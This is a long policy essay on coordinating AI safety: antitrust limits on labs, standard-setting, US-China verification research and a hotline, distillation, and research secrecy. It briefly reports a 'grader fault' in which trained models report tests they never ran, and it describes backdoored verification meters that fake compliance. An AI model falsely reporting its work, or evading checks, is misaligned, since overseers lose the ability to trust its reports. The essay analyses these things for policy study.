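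Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google. He cited airlines as an example of companies that help one another on safety. Amodei's essay, published three days earlier, says that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are "legally challenging" and will require government support. The two men disagree less than they seem to, because Lehane was speaking of cooperation on safety in general, while Amodei had in mind an agreement on how fast to develop, which is at the bottom of the table.

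Good intentions do not make an agreement of that kind legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding by a professional society of engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court held that companies or professions cannot defend a restraint on the ground that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. Joint work on safety also gives some reason for suspicion, because in 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a cooperative programme on pollution controls to delay installing the new equipment. The carmakers settled the case without admitting guilt.

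A contributor to Lawfare calls a coordinated pause the most acute form of the antitrust problem. One leading developer has said publicly that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Even this conditional offer could look like an invitation to collude, depending on how competitors responded. One advantage of Amodei's later proposal is that a law would set the pace, so companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another.

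Uncertainty about antitrust law can also deter companies from lawful sharing. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may discourage companies from joint testing and information sharing even when these are clearly beneficial. Companies can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission about a plan in advance, but according to Just Security, an answer often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. American companies have not coordinated a response to foreign developers who use distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and Just Security attributes the lack of coordination to antitrust fears.

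On 23 July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to remove the doubt. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), the sponsors' summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says companies could share threat information and assistance on listed AI security risks, such as theft, distillation and the use of American models as weapons. According to Bloomberg, the risks also include cyber and biological threats and loss of control over AI systems. Price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and would bear the burden of proof. "Threat information and assistance" sounds much more like warning others about a fault than slowing down together, so the bill would probably do little for the kind of pacing Amodei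 wants.

Google supports the bill. John Connell, a Google vice-president, says in a press release from Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) that it would give the industry "clear rules of the road" for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. A provision can still be dropped from such a bill before the final vote.

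Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' push for an exemption "a ruse". Lehane's remark partly supports them, since OpenAI says it can already cooperate on safety without an exemption. But a smaller company with fewer lawyers may need clear rules more than OpenAI does. The bill's notice requirement and burden of proof would also make it harder to disguise a cartel as a safety programme.

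### Who would write the rules

Critics of the companies' plans worry less about warnings, which help whoever receives them, than about standards, which can determine who is allowed to sell a model and at what cost. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but asks who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect.

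Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere, but objects that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise its promises when they get in the way. The government would require the whole industry to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has, so the burden of change would fall on its competitors. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks admit their supervisors because the government would fine them heavily if they refused. Without that threat, he expects the industry to capture its monitors, and cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. Bill Gates has likewise said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

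Developers that release their weights have a particular reason to worry, because a standard could shut out open models without mentioning them. For example, a standard might require every company to monitor how people use its model and to withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. A company that serves its model from its own computers could comply, but one that releases the weights could do neither once people had downloaded them. A body run by three companies that earn most of their AI revenue from closed models might not try very hard to avoid this.

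Supporters can reply that open models present extra risks and that fairness doesn't require ignoring them. A better answer is to write a standard that specifies the danger to be prevented and allows different ways of preventing it. For example, a developer of open models could remove bioweapon protocols from its training data and have testers try to retrain the model for harmful uses before its release. Open-model developers would need a vote on such rules, because they know best which ones are workable.

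The same principle applies to oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing built on companies' existing safety systems, rather than a regulator under White House control. This independence would meet part of Karpf's objection, but the standard-setters would still need funding that the companies could not cut off and some power to punish.

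Amodei has also made concessions that an incumbent protecting itself would probably resist. In the November essay he says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. These concessions would limit the damage if the federal standard were too weak. They offer less protection if it is too expensive for small developers, since stricter state laws and the threat of lawsuits would add to those developers' costs.

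## The case for working with rival states, beginning with verification

The American companies' plans for sharing mostly leave out China, which Amodei's proposal includes only at the third step. Others want rival states to work together now, starting with research on how to verify each other's claims.

Supporters of cooperation argue that each rival has a selfish reason to make the other's AI safer, because accidents and misuse cross borders. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) says that American models did the damage in the Hugging Face break-in, and that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain it. Xiao Qian, who helps to run a centre for security and strategy studies at Beijing's Tsinghua University, thinks the two countries should ask where to cooperate, not whether to.

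This argument doesn't depend on goodwill. Suppose the United States has a safety method that would cut the yearly chance of a serious accident at a Chinese developer from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, and that such an accident would do 100 units of harm to Americans. Sharing the method is then worth 5 units a year to the United States. More generally, a state gains from sharing when

$$\Delta p \times h > k$$

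Here Δ*p* is the fall in the chance of an accident at the rival, *h* is the harm the accident would do to the state that shares, and *k* is the harm to that state from whatever else the rival gains. Harm that stays inside the rival's borders doesn't count towards *h*. A state that measures its security by its lead over rivals will judge *k* to be very high, and most of the dispute over cooperation is about the size of *k*.

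Rival states should also work together on verification because neither would trust a checking method that only the other had examined. Bucknall and colleagues expect a trusted agreement to need checks on every layer of the system, from the chips up to the inspectors' procedures. They think working together from the lowest possible layer could help both sides trust the result. It would also make the method more likely to work with both countries' equipment. Methods for checking the use of computing power are still at an early stage, so much research remains to be done.

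### Four risks

Universities and companies already follow rules on working with foreign partners. They check names against sanctions lists, consult export controls and report some investments. Bucknall and colleagues found that few of these rules address the details of a particular technology, so they set out four risks that are especially relevant to AI safety research.

Joint research could advance the global frontier, making the best AI systems more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is a safety technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, but it also makes the model more useful. A state might object to such advances because it wants to be the only one to benefit, or because it thinks nobody should have the new ability.

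The research could also help the rival gain on the leader, even if it doesn't advance the frontier. If American developers already knew a training technique and Chinese developers learned it through a joint project, the best models in the world would be no better, but the American lead would shrink. Computing power given to a rival for the project could have the same effect.

Joint research could also expose sensitive information about things other than AI. To estimate what an AI-assisted cyber attack could do to a country's networks, researchers may need to know those networks in detail, and few governments would describe them to a rival.

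Finally, a partner could use the cooperation to do deliberate harm. It might misuse shared computers or plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets anyone who knows about it get around a system's protections.

### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues rate these risks as follows in four areas where governments or researchers have begun to cooperate or have proposed doing so.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
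|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification carries little risk of advancing a rival's capabilities because it tests claims about a system and doesn't try to improve it. A way to prove how much computing power a training run used, for example, would not help anyone train a better model. Formal proof methods can be an exception, since they might uncover properties of a system that its developers hadn't noticed. Partners can reduce this risk by checking only claims whose content both already know. The Open Skies Treaty works on a similar principle, allowing countries to fly over one another's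 territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Sensitive information is harder to protect. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also see its security systems, and a checking mechanism built into a chip could require knowledge of the chip's design. Some proposed mechanisms avoid the second problem by working independently of the chip.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They mostly record what people already know, so all four ratings are minimal. Developers in both countries have made voluntary safety commitments. In China, 17 companies were the first to sign commitments published by a think tank under the industry ministry. The main danger is political, because states and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.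 Bucknall and colleagues mention Chinese examples but regard them as exceptions.

Infrastructure includes shared computers and software. A jointly owned computing cluster would let researchers run safety experiments that few universities could afford, but a partner could also use it to build something harmful. The other partners would have a better chance of noticing this because they would be using the same machines. General software for running tests, such as the British institute's *Inspect*, carries much less risk.

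Evaluations pose a problem because the techniques for drawing out a model's abilities can also improve the model. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or cyber attacks may contain specialist knowledge that governments protect, and a rival might get access to the model during a joint test. Testing whether a model makes false or biased statements is much safer.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the less challenging areas, but they don't advise governments to avoid the other two. The ranking seems reasonable, but the differences are small. No risk is rated above moderate, and evaluations are never more than one step worse than verification. The ratings are also judgements, not measurements, and they cover only risks, so they cannot show which area would do the most good. Protocols may score well partly because they contain little new knowledge.

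How much a joint project reveals can depend more on the project than on its research area. One example involves the grader fault, in which a company's training teaches models to report tests they never ran. An evaluation that compares a model's report with a log of its actions would tell a Chinese developer very little about American technology. A verification project that required the blueprint of an American chip would reveal far more.

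### A flaw in the checking system

Bucknall and colleagues give an example that casts some doubt on their own ranking. When rivals build a verification system together, one might secretly insert a backdoor that lets it pretend to comply.

Two states might agree to cap the computing power in any training run and jointly design a meter for their data centres. An engineer from one state could add a fault that makes the meter count chips as idle whenever they perform a certain rare sequence of calculations. That state could then train above the cap while its meter showed a reading below it. The other state, trusting the reading, would be the only one keeping to the cap, and might be worse off than with no agreement.

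The paper rates this risk as minimal to moderate, the same as for evaluations. That may be right about how easily a partner could hide a backdoor, but a backdoor in the meter would do much more damage. It could defeat the agreement, while one in shared testing software might leak data or spoil some results.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in the open and paying people who find flaws. Open development helps, though sometimes only by luck. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression tool, after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. The contributor who planted it had spent more than two years gaining trust within the project. Publishing a design also doesn't prove that a factory followed it, and an intelligence service that found a flaw might keep it secret and exploit it.

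The case for starting with verification is strongest for research and early designs, when both sides can inspect everything and nothing yet depends on the result. Researchers could plant flaws in a practice system and count how many the other team finds. If that team missed three out of ten, neither government should rely on the real system yet. Building the system separately would not remove the problem, since each state would have even more reason to distrust a system that its rival had built alone.

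This kind of suspicion is already common. Xiao reports that China's National Vulnerability Database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. The United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power equipment on cyber security grounds.

### What researchers already do together

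Much of the existing cooperation happens in universities. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for Americans, and Bucknall and colleagues found that it still held that position. But Americans write a large majority of their safety papers without foreign co-authors.

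These figures show that scientists in the two countries can work together on safety while their governments compete. They are weaker evidence about sensitive projects, since researchers wrote these papers for publication. The last complete year of data is 2022, and conditions have worsened since. Xiao writes that researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly, and that some worry that joining a technical discussion could make it harder to travel later. She wants safe venues, online or in third countries.

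Companies have also cooperated, sometimes in ways that advanced capabilities. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Developers around the world benefited, so under Bucknall and colleagues' framework the laboratory advanced the global frontier. They also note that American joint ventures gave China's technology industry a significant boost. Neither result came from safety research, but a shared laboratory with a broad remit could easily have similar effects.

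### From Geneva to the hotline

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and an acting State Department envoy led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, says the conversation drifted into politics and trade because the Americans had brought technical experts and the Chinese had brought diplomats. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China seemed to treat the talks as one part of stabilising the whole relationship, while the United States treated them as a specialised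 channel for managing technological risk.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was not a formal agreement, and neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American administration.

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. He thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, according to Quartz (2026).

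About four months later, in September, the two sides held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including the dialogue in the trade talks gave it senior officials and a regular schedule, but it also meant that either side could be tempted to bargain AI safety against tariffs.

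Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese text, printed in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), commits the two countries to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November. They also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical, but uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", and promises the exchange "by" November. Neither text defines an incident or requires either government to report one. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

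On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, and described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the public still had not heard who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

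Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) lists no new agreement on AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new American restrictions on AI chips were testing the improved relationship. On 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next round of talks as due that month. It is unclear whether that round took place or whether the hotline is working.

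### What a hotline could do

A hotline would be most useful when an accident looks like an attack. Xiao worries that a government might mistake an AI failure for deliberate hostility and retaliate before working out what happened.

Suppose an AI agent running on Chinese computers disrupts an American power network, and officials in Washington think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that China would send a warning after 90 per cent of accidents, and would send a false one to cover 30 per cent of attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance that the event was an accident is

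$$P(\text{accident} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

The warning helps, but leaves a one-in-four chance of an attack. If the warning came with records that an attacker could convincingly fake only 5 per cent of the time, the chance of an accident would rise to about 95 per cent. Methods for proving such records genuine are a form of verification, and would be useful even if the two countries never agreed to limit anything.

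By the same numbers, the chance of an accident drops to about 13 per cent if no warning comes, so silence looks hostile. The danger is that the Chinese government might be silent because the company hadn't told it yet. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities know most about the risks but governments have the authority to handle a crisis. A hotline between governments therefore also needs a fast line from each government to its own developers. Xiao would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build something more formal over time.

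### What each side wants from the talks

The Chinese government wants its talks with Washington to be part of a wider international system. In September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, called on the two countries to discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", as quoted in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

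China has also promoted the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in Shanghai in July. At the conference there, Xi urged countries to set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Some people in Washington see the organisation as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply of chips and other AI inputs. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposes global rules that could constrain AI.

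Some Chinese commentators distrust American motives. Asia Times (2026) describes state media and commentators who thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, and who expected it to tighten its controls anyway. Xiao thinks that Washington undermines its call for cooperation by treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and that Beijing lets the Americans set the terms because it has yet to publish a clear agenda.

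Her own agenda follows the three kinds of risk in the International AI Safety Report. She considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising place to start. The two countries could name types of critical infrastructure to protect from AI-assisted attacks, and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities they consider unacceptable. On failures of advanced systems, she proposes a permanent technical working group to compare tests, incident reports and release practices. She expects the wider social effects of AI, such as those on children and employment, to be the least politically sensitive subject.

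In October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a more demanding agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China–US AI dialogue will discuss in November"). Citing a person involved on the Chinese side, the article listed three practical directions for the talks: agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, settling which incidents to report and how quickly, and giving China and other countries a full part in wider discussions. It also called for consequences for a side that failed to report. The article quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could start building trust while the federal government moved more slowly.

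MacCarthy and Schonander want much less than that. They propose that the two sides regularly exchange technical practices, without either making its actions conditional on the other doing the same. The exchange would begin with a short list of risks: cyber attacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. They would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. They think the two sides could discuss how to make open models more secure, but that the United States shouldn't use the talks to press China to restrict them.

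Other Americans are more ambitious. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who supports tighter export controls but also wants safety agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. They also cite the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks the talks could produce a crisis mechanism with red lines for areas such as cyber operations and model theft. McGuire's position shows that a government could try to slow a rival while cooperating with it on safety, although Chinese officials may find the combination hard to trust.

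These proposals overlap most on incident reports and testing. Incident reporting falls under protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the easier areas. Testing is a form of evaluation, and could reveal much more if the officials exchanged methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. Neither government has announced joint research on how to check whether the other is keeping an agreement. That is understandable while there is no agreement to check, and MacCarthy and Schonander would not seek one. But reliable methods could take years to develop. Governments that waited for a crisis before starting would have to choose between trusting a rival's word and having no agreement.

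## The case for keeping safety research close

Joint funding, exchanges between companies and work with rival states would give more people access to safety research. Some people want its producers to limit who receives it. These include people who work on national security and want to keep an American advantage over China, and safety researchers who fear their own results could speed up the technology they worry about. They argue that a lead gives a developer time to be careful, that joint work gives a rival access to more than the research itself, and that some findings are dangerous no matter who has them.

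### Time to be careful

A developer that is months ahead can hold back a model for extra tests and still release it first, while one that is a week ahead probably can't. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024 when he urged American companies to guard their research secrets against China. He thought the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on alignment when the danger was greatest. Amodei's plan for a joint slowdown relies on the same idea.

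If the leader is *L* days ahead and a shared safety finding saves the follower *s* days of work, the leader has only *L* − *s* days left for caution. For example, a finding that saves the follower 30 days cuts a 90-day lead to 60.

This argument applies even if the follower isn't malicious, but only if the leader is more careful than the follower and uses its lead to take precautions. Keeping findings secret doesn't make a company safer if it uses its lead to win customers or to start training the next model sooner.

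### How far ahead the leaders are

The lead of closed models over models with downloadable weights is the easiest to measure, because outsiders can test both. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on an index of capability tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Earlier lags at release ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

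Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes two, one based on a different index and the other on the length of tasks that models can complete. In *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the gap in cyber security at six to seven months.

| Measure | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
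| Epoch Capabilities Index (Mozilla) | September 2026 | about 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Cyber security (Mantell and Stewart) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are only a rough guide to the American lead over China. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lead longer. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. And some open models are American, including Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind.

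America's lead of three to seven months is enough for some serious testing, but no single American company has that much time. In October, according to Mantell and Stewart, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with one from Google close behind. If Anthropic held back a model for two months, it might stay ahead of Moonshot, but OpenAI or Google could easily overtake it. American companies can use most of the national lead for caution only if they agree to slow down together or a law makes them. Preserving lead time is a much better reason for American companies to keep secrets from China than from one another.

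### What secrecy adds to the lead

Much of the American lead in AI comes from things other than safety research, such as greater computing power. If a company shared its check for the grader fault, in which training teaches a model to report tests it never ran, the company would still have all its chips. Sharing a complete training method could save a competitor much more work than sharing the check. Measurement can partly settle how often safety research improves capabilities.

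Suppose each day of extra care lowers the leader's chance of a serious accident by *r*, and that sharing a finding lowers the follower's chance by Δ*p*. If the leader would have spent its whole lead on caution, sharing reduces the expected number of accidents when

$$\Delta p > r \times s$$

Suppose 90 days of extra care would cut the leader's chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, or by a thirtieth of a percentage point per day. Sharing a test that saves the follower 9 days would then leave the leader 9 fewer days for that care, raising its risk by 0.3 points. If the test also cuts the follower's chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, sharing it is clearly worthwhile. Sharing a training method that saves the follower 45 days would raise the leader's risk by 1.5 points, so the leader should keep the method private unless sharing it would lower the follower's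 risk by more than that.

The numbers are invented, and they leave out any harm the follower might do on purpose with a stronger model. They also leave out what happens after the lead runs out. A follower three months behind will have a model as capable as today's best in about three months, whether or not anyone has told it about the grader fault. If it hasn't found the fault by then, its model may make the same false reports. If it also releases the weights, people everywhere, including in the leader's own country, will run the faulty model.

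A short lead weakens the case for secrecy because the leader has less time for caution and the follower has less time to find a safety fix on its own before needing it. A leader that was three years ahead would have time to keep a finding secret for a year and share it later.

### Access to people, methods and systems

National security analysts tend to worry more about what a rival would do with better AI than about accidents. Before the September summit, *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, urged President Trump to reject any deal that weakened controls on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or other technology useful to China's military and intelligence services. It also advised officials to doubt that guardrails nobody could verify or enforce would constrain China. That doubt is a reason to do verification research, as long as the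 research doesn't give away something more valuable.

Joint safety research might expose a company's capabilities work, because people on a joint project learn a lot that never appears in the final paper. A Chinese engineer who helped an American company repair a faulty grader could find out which tasks the company trains on, how it divides its computing power and which of its staff know the most. Even an engineer with no wish to pass this on could be required to, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

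A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In 2024 the US Justice Department also indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Neither case involved joint safety research. The military researchers used models that American companies sell, and the engineer was an employee. A joint safety project would add another route to the same knowledge, but probably a narrower one than either of these.

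### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies believe distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, and that the companies have sent millions of requests to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024.

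The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the companies allegedly opened fraudulent accounts and sent requests through resellers that removed identifying details. Some allegedly used prompts that led a model to describe the reasoning behind its answer, which American companies usually hide. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not accuse the government of directing them.

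China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral, common technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry accused the United States of double standards and of trying to preserve a monopoly. It offered to discuss AI risks in the two governments' planned dialogue, but threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

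Both sides agree that distillation is common, and the American agencies acknowledge that it has legitimate uses. The two sides disagree about its scale, the alleged deception, and whose rules apply. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

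It is also unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Some of the documented projects were small. In one from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. The best test would be to retrain a leading Chinese model without the American outputs, but only its developer could do that.

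Distillation is good evidence that a rival can gain a lot from access to a model, but weak evidence for keeping safety research secret. Distillers train their own models on the answers a model gives to customers, so a company would be just as exposed if it stopped publishing safety research. To counter distillation, the agencies want companies, the government and allied countries to share more information about distillers.

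The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers, without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. This could hinder safety research, because an outside tester whom a company mistook for a distiller could publish wrong conclusions about the model.

The White House has also warned that distillation could weaken the safety features of AI systems, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). If Chinese models are acquiring American abilities without the safeguards, that is a reason to share the safeguards, because withholding them would not remove the abilities.

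### Export controls and research-security rules

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. The US Commerce Department's Commerce Control List covers items that may need an export licence, including some encryption software and advanced chips. The chip controls are meant to protect the American lead in AI, and in November 2026 the US government announced that it would tighten them again. A joint laboratory in China could not freely import the best American chips for its safety experiments. Even within the United States, a company may need a licence to show controlled technology to a foreign employee who is not a permanent resident, because the law treats this as an export to the employee's country.

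Export controls generally don't cover published information, or basic research that its authors intend to publish. A Chinese and an American university can usually write a safety paper together and put it online, but two companies that exchange the same kind of technical detail in confidence may need a licence. Researchers who accept limits on publication can also lose the exemption. Partners who try to keep a sensitive finding within a small group may therefore face more legal obstacles than those who publish everything.

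Universities have further checks. Bucknall and colleagues describe guidance for researchers on considering whether somebody could misuse their results, whether a partner has military links, and what the political conditions are in the partner's country. For companies, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign investments that may affect national security. Such rules rarely cover technical details, so a test for the grader fault would get much the same treatment as the training method that repairs it, even though the method reveals far more.

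### Findings that are dangerous in anyone's hands

Publishing a finding can be risky even if no rival country is involved. When software developers publish a security fix, they also show attackers what was broken. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open model could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Keeping a fix secret permanently would leave users vulnerable, so it is better to shorten the time between publishing it and delivering it. That may be harder for AI companies if a fix requires retraining a model.

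In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, announced that most of its alignment research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. The Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction the outlet had yet seen to the risks of open research.

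MIRI's *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018) uses two examples from mathematics to explain the worry that sharing alignment research could help make AI more powerful. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest error a calculation could contain. It makes results more reliable without making computers faster, and everyone should have alignment ideas of this kind. Researchers relied on probability theory to develop methods that recognise a cat in a photograph, although the theory can't do this by itself. An alignment idea of that kind might lead to more powerful AI years later. MIRI thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind an idea would be.

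MIRI also meant the policy to help its researchers think. Some had been avoiding ideas they might later regret publishing, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and getting useful criticism would be harder, donors would have less work to judge it by, and other researchers might waste time on problems it had already solved. It still expected its research to go faster overall.

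MIRI conceded in 2018 that if advanced AI was already close, new theory would have little time to affect capabilities, so there would be less reason to hide it. This concession matters more now than it did then, but it would not apply to a practical training method, which a competitor could use within weeks.

The policy had exceptions from early on. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, a new researcher says he and the organisation agreed that his own work should be public. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) explains that MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority in 2024 because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. Longterm Wiki quotes MIRI's admission that its main research initiative had "largely failed".

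Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since alignment theory is difficult and open projects fail too. But outsiders can't judge how good the unpublished work was, learn much from what went wrong, or easily tell how much work there was. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee suggested that people may overestimate how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI.

### What companies hold back

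Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The company delayed papers it considered strategic by up to six months. It blocked others, including some with sensitive information about its Gemini models (ITdaily, *Gemini Above All*). The main reason the scientists gave was competition. One researcher could not imagine Google now publishing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as it did in 2017 (Xataka On, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

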